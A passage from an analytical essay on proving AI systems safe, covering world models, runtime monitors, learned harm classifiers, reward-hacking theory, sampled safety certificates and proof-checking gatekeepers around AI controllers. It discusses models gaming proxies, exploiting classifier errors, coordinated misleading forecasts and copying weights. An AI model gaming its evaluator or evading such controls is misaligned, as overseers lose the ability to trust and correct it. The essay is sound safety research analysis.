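The same idea works for missing data. A model can use probabilities where people know them and nondeterminism elsewhere. Nondeterminism means listing the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and a proof then has to hold for every possibility listed. A model can also combine the two, as in "this valve fails with a probability between 0 and 2%". Unknown human behaviour can be included as a list of everything a person might do.

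A model can also leave out small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, and the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers represented this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann concedes that nobody has certified how much the springs might differ from the real contact.

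To catch the remaining errors, she proposes a runtime monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If the temperature reaches 51, the model was wrong, and the system switches to a more cautious mode. She adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them.

Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such overapproximations could be both sound and informative, and said that a monitor would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The remark about monitors seems wrong, because the guarantee is conditional. The proof shows that R follows from E and S, and the monitor checks whether E is still true.

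However, a monitor helps only if it can detect a departure from the model before harm occurs. A sensor reading outside the range the model assumes may leave time to shut down a machine. But if someone acts on a chatbot's advice in a way the model excluded, the first sign may be their admission to hospital.

### A robot and a reader

Whether a sound model can also be informative depends a good deal on what it describes. One example is a warehouse robot that must never be moving when it touches a person. It travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. The world model allows people to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and includes nothing about where they are going or why.

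In half a second a person can cover 1 metre. So the robot meets the requirement if it starts to brake before anyone is within 1.25 metres, and it can work freely the rest of the time. (This assumes that it always detects people and that its brakes work.)

Somebody who runs can exceed the speed limit that the model assumes for people. To be safe, the engineers could raise that limit to 13 metres per second, which is faster than anyone has ever run. The braking distance then grows to 6.75 metres. The robot could still work in a large hall, but it would hardly move in a busy aisle. A looser model makes the robot less useful here, but for a wide range of limits the model is sound and the robot is still worth having.

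A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. An easy way is to use a model that allows a person to do anything at all after reading any reply, which is sound. But if we require that nobody come to harm in the painkiller example from the previous section, the verifier rejects every reply, including a refusal, because the model allows an overdose after any of them.

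Suppose instead that harm means being worse off than with no reply, which is Richens and colleagues' definition with silence as the default action. Silence now meets the safety requirement because it is the default. Every other response still fails, because the model includes a reader who would have been fine without it but gets hurt after reading it. The chatbot can therefore be proved safe only if it never replies.

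A useful model of how people react to text would have to rule out some reactions. People have a top running speed, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what they might do in response to a text.

Statistics might supply a weaker kind of limit. If the rule allows 50 dangerous cases per million readers, and the model predicts that an answer will lead to between 5 and 40, the verifier can approve it. If the predicted range is 5 to 80, the verifier can't, even if the true figure is 10. (These figures are invented.) The upper end of the range would have to come from past conversations. That may be reasonable for a chatbot whose replies resemble those in the data, but it isn't for a system that searches for unusually persuasive replies, since these may affect people in ways the data never showed.

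Ammann doesn't claim to have a sound model of psychology. She says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out over large numbers. She still recommends it for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. The plan is to contain such a system by giving it a formally stated task and having it return a solution with a proof that the solution is correct and unique. The system could then only give that answer or none, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves almost no room for manipulation.

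The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has that form. Ordinary conversation mostly doesn't, because nearly every question has many acceptable answers. Where necessary, Ammann would relax the requirement and limit how much information the choice of answer can carry. This allows more tasks but weakens the protection.

### Two specifications for a DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed that machines that make DNA to order should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that the DNA is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they meant a much simpler requirement, that the machine make only sequences on an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board.

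| | "Makes nothing dangerous" | "Makes only approved sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | What the DNA could do to people | Whether each order is on the list |
| World model | Human biology | The machine and ways to tamper with it |
| Who decides what is dangerous | The model | The board, in advance |
| Harmless orders it refuses | Those that the model can't clear | Those that the board hasn't reviewed |

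The first specification is short and most people would accept it. Almost all the difficulty is in the biology. Ammann suggests a sound overapproximation, which would test only whether a virus could enter human cells at all and forbid anything that might. She acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she builds on it is beyond current capabilities.

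The second specification requires the machine to compare an order with a list, which is an ordinary software problem. Proving that the machine meets it rules out dangerous output only if everything on the list is harmless, so the board still has to judge the biology. Moving that judgment from the proof to the board makes it easier, because the board can consider one sequence at a time, before anyone makes it, and leave out any it has doubts about. The drawback is that researchers who need new sequences have to wait for a review.

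Even this specification needs a model of the machine. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or altered circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. A proof about such hardware would also rest on a model of what an attacker can physically do to it.

A list of approved replies would be just as easy to enforce on a chatbot, but the chatbot could no longer answer questions the list didn't cover.

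### How errors in a model add up

Most world models will be slightly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how this affects a guarantee over many steps. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the probability that it is right for all n steps is

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Steps | Model right throughout, ε = 0.001 | Model right throughout, ε = 0.00001 |
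|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

A figure of 37% means that in 63% of runs the proof stops applying at some point, after which safety depends on luck or good engineering. The system isn't necessarily unsafe in those runs, because many errors will be harmless.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at each step, whatever happened before. Without knowing how the errors are related, one can guarantee only a 1 − nε probability of no errors, which is zero for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001.

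The value of ε may also be too optimistic. Engineers would normally estimate it from ordinary operation, but a system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates. The bridge that meets every rule and falls down has the same problem.

Ammann suggests verifying the system for a short period at a time and then checking it again. This helps if engineers use new observations between runs to correct the model, or if the system can stop safely when they can't verify the next run. Dividing the run doesn't help by itself, because ten runs of 100 steps give 0.905^10, the same 37% as one run of 1,000 steps.

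How anyone could know ε depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they offer. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and in how the system works. A chatbot that developers release after red-teaming is at this level. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, whose errors people can measure only by testing. Level 2 is a trained system that generates causal models. People test this system by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, experts in the field have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

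### A third obstacle

Smith describes a program that should split a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. The error is in the specification, which should have excluded 1 as a factor, and it has nothing to do with the physical world. At Thule, the requirement to raise the alarm only for a real attack was clear enough, but the model of what a radar might detect was wrong.

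Errors in the specification and errors in the world model need different remedies. People have to decide which outcomes are acceptable, but they have to find out which outcomes will follow. For example, an experiment can refute a claim about how many readers misuse an answer, but not the view that 50 cases per million are acceptable. This is a good reason to treat the lack of a sound world model as a third obstacle, separate from specification.

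One might object that the difficulty of modeling the world is really a problem of computation. If Omohundro is right that the physics of everyday life is complete, a checker with no computational limits could use the laws of physics as its world model, and nobody would need a theory of biology. This might even work for some questions about viruses, because human bodies are fairly similar.

But the checker would also need a starting state. A chatbot has only a few lines of text from its reader, which are compatible with an enormous variety of brains, including some that would respond to a harmless reply by doing something terrible. A proof that covered them all would have to return to the model in which a reader may do anything. Better data about readers would help with this problem in a way that more computation would not.

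Counting the world model separately changes which obstacle is binding:

| Property | What is missing | Binding obstacle if the world model is part of the specification | Binding obstacle if it is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image don't change a network's answer | A fast enough checker | Checking | Checking |
| A DNA synthesiser makes nothing dangerous | A sound model of biology | Specification | World model |
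| A chatbot never harms its readers | An agreed definition of harm and a sound model of readers | Specification | None alone, since a proof needs both |

(The last two rows assume that a gatekeeper could evaluate the missing pieces at a reasonable cost. If it couldn't, those proofs would need a faster checker as well.)

One research programme's recent history suggests that modelling remains difficult while AI makes other parts of the work easier. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools, because frontier models had improved faster than expected, and decided to broaden the tools instead. The first research question in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* is now how to expand the types of systems that people can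 formally model, write safety specifications for and prove things about. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The urgency of both fields may be enough to explain the choice, but they are also fields in which engineers designed the systems they have to model.

Counting missing scientific knowledge as a separate obstacle partly weakens the thesis that specification is what keeps people from proving frontier models safe. Nobody has a formal statement of harmlessness, but some of the evidence usually given for this, such as the unknown effects of a new virus, shows a lack of scientific knowledge that would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of harm.

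## Learned and plain-language specifications

Nobody has written a formula for "harmful" that works for chatbots, but people can often tell whether a particular reply is harmful. Developers can collect these judgments and train a network to imitate them, or write rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them. Either way, they get a function that a computer can evaluate.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models and verifiers, by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

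| Level | The safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Rules in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | A logical formula that uses trained networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that AI systems write and people audit |
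| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks are at level 3, and a hand-written definition of harmlessness would be at level 6. Levels 2 and 4 don't need such a definition because they leave the difficult concepts to a trained network.

### Where the learned part goes

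At level 4, a formula contains a learned predicate, which is a trained network that decides whether a concept applies. A household robot might have to satisfy

G [child_near(image) ⇒ speed = 0]

where G means "at all times" and a network computes child_near from the camera image. The rest is ordinary logic that anyone can audit. The network's mistakes also have predictable effects. A false alarm stops the robot needlessly, and a missed child lets it keep moving, so engineers can make the network more sensitive and accept more stops.

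A constitution here is a document that describes in plain language how a model should behave. Developers already use such documents to generate feedback during training. To use one as a specification, they would choose a judge model, show it the constitution, the prompt and the chatbot's reply, and require that every reply be one the judge says complies. People can read and criticise the text, which they can't do with a network's weights. But the judge determines what the text means in practice, so the same constitution may permit different replies if developers upgrade the judge.

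A network can also be the entire specification. A harm classifier takes a prompt and a reply and returns "accept" or "reject". A reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, returns a score instead, and setting a minimum score turns it into a classifier. A judge model with a fixed constitution is also a classifier, so proofs about all three have the same form.

### What a proof about a classifier would establish

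Let f be the chatbot, C the classifier and X the set of prompts that the proof should cover. The property is

C(x, f(x)) = accept, for every x in X

This specification is completely formal, and nobody has to define harm any more. But a verifier now has to analyse f and C as if they were one network, and C may itself be a large language model. Today's tools already have difficulty with image transformers of fewer than 80,000 parameters. Part of the specification obstacle has therefore become a checking obstacle.

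C's errors also become permitted behaviour. Suppose the two-unit network from the first section sets the dose of a drug, and nobody has written down the safe limit. The developers have two labelled examples, a safe dose of 0.7 and an unsafe dose of 1.4, and their classifier C puts the boundary halfway, at 1.05. The network's output never exceeds 1, so a verifier can prove that C accepts every dose the network sets. If the real limit is 0.8, some of those doses are too high.

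Verifying the classifier as well wouldn't help, because proving that C recognises harm correctly requires the definition of harm that C was supposed to replace. People can only test C against more human judgments. Comparing f with C is also less informative if both learned from the same data, since they may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a pedestrian detector used as its own specification always passes, even when it misses pedestrians.

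The theorem about two networks does not apply to a gatekeeper that runs C on each reply. This supports premise 4 of the thesis, that engineers with a correct definition could arrange a check that takes little compute. The specification obstacle remains, because no one has proved that C's outputs match what people mean by harm.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a language model that can produce every finite string, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Otherwise, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs. The rule "C accepts the reply" is always decidable, because running C decides it. A rule about what a program would do when run is generally undecidable, and in that case C must disagree with the rule on infinitely many outputs.

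The theorem doesn't show how often those outputs occur in use, and exact filters exist for outputs of limited length, though they may take too long to run. Großmann describes a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. They also find settings in which filtering outputs is intractable. Some models may therefore have no classifier that is both accurate and efficient, which limits the support that gatekeepers give to premise 4.

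### Data don't settle the definition

More human judgments would have moved the drug classifier's boundary closer to 0.8. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data can't identify a unique reward function, even with infinite data.

Suppose people always prefer an excellent reply to a bland one, and a bland one to a harmful one. Two reward functions fit these choices equally well:

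| Reply | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| Bland | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 |

A chatbot that is excellent half the time and harmful the other half averages 0.5 under both functions. One that is always bland gets 0.9 under function 1 and 0.1 under function 2, so it ranks above the erratic chatbot under function 1 and below it under function 2. No number of additional choices between single replies would show which function is right.

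Asking people about gambles would help here. Developers could also assume that people choose less consistently when two replies are close in value, and infer how far apart the replies are from how often people disagree. But the result would depend on that assumption, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many reward-learning methods are highly sensitive to such assumptions. They suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications differ, so that people can judge those cases directly. That would catch the erratic chatbot if the system compared it with the bland one.

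### Optimisation finds the errors

A classifier that is wrong about one reply in a million may still be inadequate, depending on how the chatbot chooses its replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Goodhart's law affects language models. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

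*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example from legal reasoning. When a model was trained against a proxy for quality, its score rose but its correctness didn't. Its answers became longer, contained more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. The paper proves that answering this way is the best strategy when a proxy scores only surface features and doesn't penalise abstaining.

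Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such failures are possible at all. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

A pair of proxy and true reward is hackable if the proxy can score the worse of two policies higher. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

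Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 with both the proxy and the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 with the proxy and 1 with the owner. So the worse policy again scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies with near-maximal proxy scores doesn't help, because that set also includes every small variation on some policy.

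If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. But the existence proof constructs the proxy by adjusting the true reward, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that reward. The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for world models. With a large enough set of policies, a model whose ranking of them differs from their real ranking will put some pair the wrong way round, unless one of the rankings is trivial. For world models, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee an exception.

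The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable if it misjudges a single pair of policies by a tiny amount, even if training would never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before further training. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking then occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a proxy can have many errors and still be safe to optimise.

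Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe. They cover objectives that score outcomes, including those derived from human feedback or a constitution. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and an agent with the right limits on its abilities is both safe and useful.

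These demanding conditions require the agent to know its environment exactly and find the best policy for its objective, and they require nearly all possible outcomes to be much worse than the present. The result is more relevant to a future system that plans over the whole world than to a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers.

A specification also has an advantage over a reward if a system can satisfy it completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues want, because the system then gains nothing by optimizing further. If C only has to accept a reply, an ordinary polite answer is enough. But if developers train f until the proof succeeds, or if f pursues another goal and needs C to accept its replies along the way, the easiest way to get a reply accepted may be to exploit one of C's errors.

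### Certificates from samples

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs allow a stated error rate, for a stated distribution of uses and a stated adversary. Researchers can estimate such rates without analysing a model's weights. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. For example, a Lumos program can link questions with similar meanings in a graph and turn random paths through the graph into conversations. The model responds, a judge marks each response, and a standard statistical formula converts the number of failures into bounds on the failure rate.

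One certificate covers Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain. The certificate shows with high confidence that at most 10% of the model's responses were safe.

A certificate of safety needs far more samples. Suppose the judge finds no failures in 10,000 independent prompts. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

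(1 − p)^10,000

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.03%. At that rate, a billion prompts would still produce 300,000 failures.

| Samples without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
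| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The bound assumes that people will use the chatbot as the distribution describes. But someone who finds a prompt that defeats the chatbot can post it online, and thousands of others may send it the same day.

The bound also depends on the judge being right. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the bound doubles to 0.06%. If it never recognises a dangerous dose stated in spoonfuls, no sample, however large, provides a bound on that kind of failure.

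Sampling one reply per prompt can also miss replies the model gives only occasionally. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates bounds for a single prompt. Its verifier builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. An oracle accepts or rejects each completed reply. The oracle can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply, including a trained classifier or a judge model.

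Suppose the accepted replies so far have a total probability of 0.6, the rejected ones 0.15, and the unexplored part of the tree 0.25. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 0.6 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues calculated sound bounds of this kind for models with up to 70 billion parameters, in about two minutes per prompt. These models are much larger than the competition verifiers can handle, but each bound covers only one prompt and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible replies grows quickly with length.

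So far the method has mostly proved that models are unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 90%, so a prompt certified as safe may still get an unacceptable reply up to 10% of the time. In a toxicity test with adversarial instructions, they certified 279 of 300 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one as safe, and couldn't classify the other 20.

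Wadhwa and colleagues also combined these bounds with random sampling. In a privacy test, the oracle rejected any reply with an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each of the five models. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle.

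### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

A classifier commits to one interpretation of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping many theories about the world and what counts as harm, and blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much danger. Each theory has a probability given the data so far, and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. With invented figures:

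| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.1%, which is far too low if theory C is true. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest prediction among the theories they keep. With α = 0.05, they keep A and B, and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.005, they also keep C, and the bound is 60%.

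Let P(τ*) be the probability that the system gave the true theory before it saw any data. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ · P(τ*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. The true theory must be among the candidates and start with a probability above zero.

This guarantee makes the system more cautious. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10^−8. A very pessimistic theory with a probability of one in ten million could then be enough to block an action. A theory that describes the whole world in detail would probably have a prior much lower than one in a million.

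In a small experiment, an agent chose among ten actions, any of which could cause an explosion if its reward was too high. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent.

The method also handles ambiguous data differently from a reward model. Suppose H means "harm occurred" in one theory and "someone recorded that harm occurred" in another. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. A reward model might learn either meaning, but a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories and uses the more pessimistic one. Bengio and colleagues assume, however, that someone has already specified harm, perhaps in ordinary language. Their open problems include turning such a description into a variable with probabilities, estimating the probabilities efficiently, and correcting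 for errors in the estimates.

The estimates would come from a trained network, which could itself be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address this risk in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They would train a network only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes a specified harm despite the guardrail.

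The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors and that training doesn't favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are rare because each would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Safety is also defined relative to what an ideal reasoner could infer from the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The step that separates facts from people's claims in the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

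The argument depends on coordination, so it applies only to harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance. A takeover that required hundreds of misleading forecasts might qualify. The argument offers no guarantee against honest mistakes, such as a single wrong answer about a child's dose of painkiller.

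## Proving limits on actions instead of harmlessness

Ammann and Omohundro want to avoid both obstacles by proving a narrower property of the system that contains the AI, for example that a power grid stays within its safe range whatever commands the AI sends it. Such a proof doesn't require defining harm or analyzing the model's internals.

### Specifying the system around the model

Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach for components whose task nobody can define, such as the pedestrian detector in their braking example. Engineers can start from the minimum distance the whole car must keep and work out which of the detector's errors could bring the car closer than that.

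Many detection errors can't cause harm. If a car brakes the same way for dogs and pedestrians, confusing the two does no damage. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. Missing an obstacle 100 metres away is therefore harmless if the detector picks it up within two seconds, but missing one 20 metres away could be fatal.

The same approach works for some systems built on language models. Nobody can formally define a good holiday, but a travel company can require that its booking assistant never spend more than £500 without a customer's approval. The requirement is easy to state because every payment goes through software that records the amount.

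### How a gatekeeper works

A gatekeeper enforces such a requirement by standing between the AI and whatever the AI is supposed to control. It uses the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, in this order:

1. People write a world model and a safety specification.
2. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan or a small control program, together with a proof that the output meets the specification in that world model.
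3. A small program checks every step of the proof. It also confirms that the proof concerns this output and this specification, since a correct proof of some other claim would be useless.
4. If the check succeeds, the output takes effect. If it fails, the gatekeeper discards the output and the system falls back on something that people have already shown to be safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proving limits on actions works even with an AI that nobody understands or trusts. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author wanted, and checking a proof takes so little computation that simple hardware can do it. In a discussion of the project list *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro adds that an AI that can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

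Finding a proof can be hard because there are many possible next steps at each point and most lead nowhere. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the work grows roughly with the length of the proof, regardless of how many attempts failed before it was found. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) therefore recommends that a person read the short statement of what the proof establishes and a formal system check the long proof.

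Efficient proof checking wouldn't help if every proof were astronomically long, as proofs about a frontier model's weights may be. But a gatekeeper requires proofs about plans instead of weights. A verifier that analyses a network has to deal with whatever weights training produced, whereas an AI that can't prove one plan safe can look for another that is good enough and easier to prove safe.

This advantage disappears if the AI's proposed output is itself a huge neural network. Omohundro therefore wants the AI to produce a program, a control policy or a simple network.

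### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an AI has to design a controller that keeps a grid's frequency close to 50 hertz. Let x be the deviation from 50. The specification is that x always stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The world model, with invented numbers and far fewer variables than a real grid, is

x′ = x + 0.001(u + w)

Here x′ is the deviation one step later and u is the extra power, in megawatts, that the controller orders. The variable w is any surplus of power that nobody foresaw, and the model assumes that it lies between −50 and 50. (A negative surplus is a shortage, which lowers the frequency.)

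The AI proposes the rule u = −500x, which orders less power when the frequency is too high and more when it is too low. Substituting this into the model gives

x′ = 0.5x + 0.001w

If x is in the safe range, 0.5x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.001w lies between −0.05 and 0.05. So x′ lies between −0.15 and 0.15, which is also in the safe range. The same argument applies to every later step, so a grid that starts in the safe range stays there for as long as the model is right. This short proof covers infinitely many sequences of disturbances.

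If the AI had proposed u = −2,500x, the controller would overreact. A deviation of 0.2 would become −0.3 in one step even without a disturbance. This proposal would have no valid proof, so the gatekeeper would reject it however persuasively the AI argued for it.

The search was easy here, since any multiplier from 250 to 1,750 would have worked. Real operators also have to decide which power stations to run. With 40 stations there are about a trillion combinations, and finding the cheapest one that meets demand may take a long search. Confirming that a given combination meets demand takes about 40 additions. The gatekeeper doesn't have to confirm that it is the cheapest, because the specification concerns only safety.

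That also means a proof of safety doesn't make a controller useful. For example, a controller might keep the frequency in range by cutting off half the customers. Ammann suggests writing a separate specification for performance and combining it with the safety specification in a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system has to reach certain states while avoiding others.

The proof still depends on the limits on w. Seshia and colleagues suggest working back from a specification to the weakest assumptions about the environment that would guarantee it, then monitoring those assumptions while the system runs. In this example the controller tolerates any w between −100 and 100, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2. The operators then know that they have a 50-megawatt margin beyond what the model assumes, and which reading should set off an alarm. With a steady surplus of 120 megawatts, a grid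 that started at a deviation of 0.1 would leave the safe range in two steps.

### Always keeping a way back

The proof was short because the controller was a single line of algebra. An operator might prefer a large neural network that uses less fuel, but a proof about that network would face the checking obstacle again. Ammann describes an alternative, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

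A state can be safe without being recoverable. Suppose now that the power stations can change their total output by at most 50 megawatts per step, that the grid is at exactly 50 hertz, and that there is currently a surplus of 100 megawatts. As before, each megawatt of surplus adds 0.001 hertz per step. The backup controller cuts the surplus by 50 megawatts per step until none is left. Ignoring unforeseen changes, the advanced controller's possible orders include these:

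| Surplus that the advanced controller orders | Deviation after one step | Highest deviation if the backup then takes over | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 megawatts | 0.15 | 0.30 | Refused |
| 100 megawatts | 0.10 | 0.15 | Allowed |
| 50 megawatts | 0.05 | 0.05 | Allowed |

An order for 150 megawatts would leave the grid within its safe range after one step. But the backup could then no longer cut the surplus fast enough to keep the grid in that range, so the system rejects the order and switches to the backup at once.

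If the advanced controller orders 100 megawatts, the order is carried out. If it orders 100 again at the next step, the system blocks the order, because carrying it out would raise the deviation to 0.20 and then to 0.25 under the backup. The backup instead takes over at a deviation of 0.10 and stops the rise at 0.15.

The advanced controller can be a neural network of any size, because the verifier checks its next order, not its weights. Every order that passes leaves the grid in a state the backup can handle, so the backup can take over if a later order fails the check or the check takes too long. In Ammann's description, the verifier looks at least two steps ahead, which leaves one step to make the switch.

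This only works where a backup exists. A grid operator can disconnect some customers, and a car can usually brake. Nobody can take back a secret once it is public, or bad advice once someone has read it, so the check has to succeed before the system takes actions like these.

### Actions and content

The grid, the car and the booking assistant each have an interface with a limited set of well-defined actions, such as ordering 50 megawatts or paying £200. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) similarly restricts its guarantees to defined actions, the events they cause and the state of the system, so the guarantees don't cover properties such as truthfulness.

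A hospital could therefore prove that its chatbot never changes a prescription without a doctor's approval, but it couldn't prove in the same way that the chatbot's advice about the prescription is sound, or that the chatbot doesn't talk a patient out of taking the medicine. In the painkiller example, sending a reply is a single permitted action, and whether the reply is helpful or dangerous depends entirely on its content. A gatekeeper could block every reply, but that would give the same useless guarantee as assuming that a reader might do anything.

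How much a proof of limits on actions leaves out depends on what the AI does. For an agent that runs servers, many of the worst outcomes require a definable action, such as deleting a database or copying the model's weights. If people use the same model for conversation, most of what they get from it is the content of its replies, which limits on actions barely restrict.

### The objection about scope

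Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Anthropic's technical staff but speaks only personally on this subject, declined an offer to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. One of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints is that advocates change the scope of their claims. They argue that guaranteed safe AI is feasible in closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but they argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, which would have to cover the systems that people talk to. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that the two claims often come from different people.

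Ammann accepts the narrow scope, limiting it to domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. She argues that the approach still matters because engineers could reuse the same process to build many narrow applications. If these secured enough critical infrastructure, a hostile person or a rogue AI could do less damage.

Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She expects current safety methods, such as testing and further training, to be inadequate for systems in this range. A more capable system might get around the world model in a way no physicist had thought of.

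She also expects that rivals could verify agreements without trusting each other. Two companies might agree to limit the computation used to train any one model, and each could then prove that its data centre had kept to the limit. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing anything else, would let them do this without disclosing what they had trained. Counting operations doesn't require a definition of harm, though the companies would still need hardware they could trust to count them correctly.

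I find Ammann's position consistent, because her claims about importance and feasibility concern the same domains. The complaint applies more strongly to the subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). That path leaves out conversation, which is much of what people now use general-purpose AI for.

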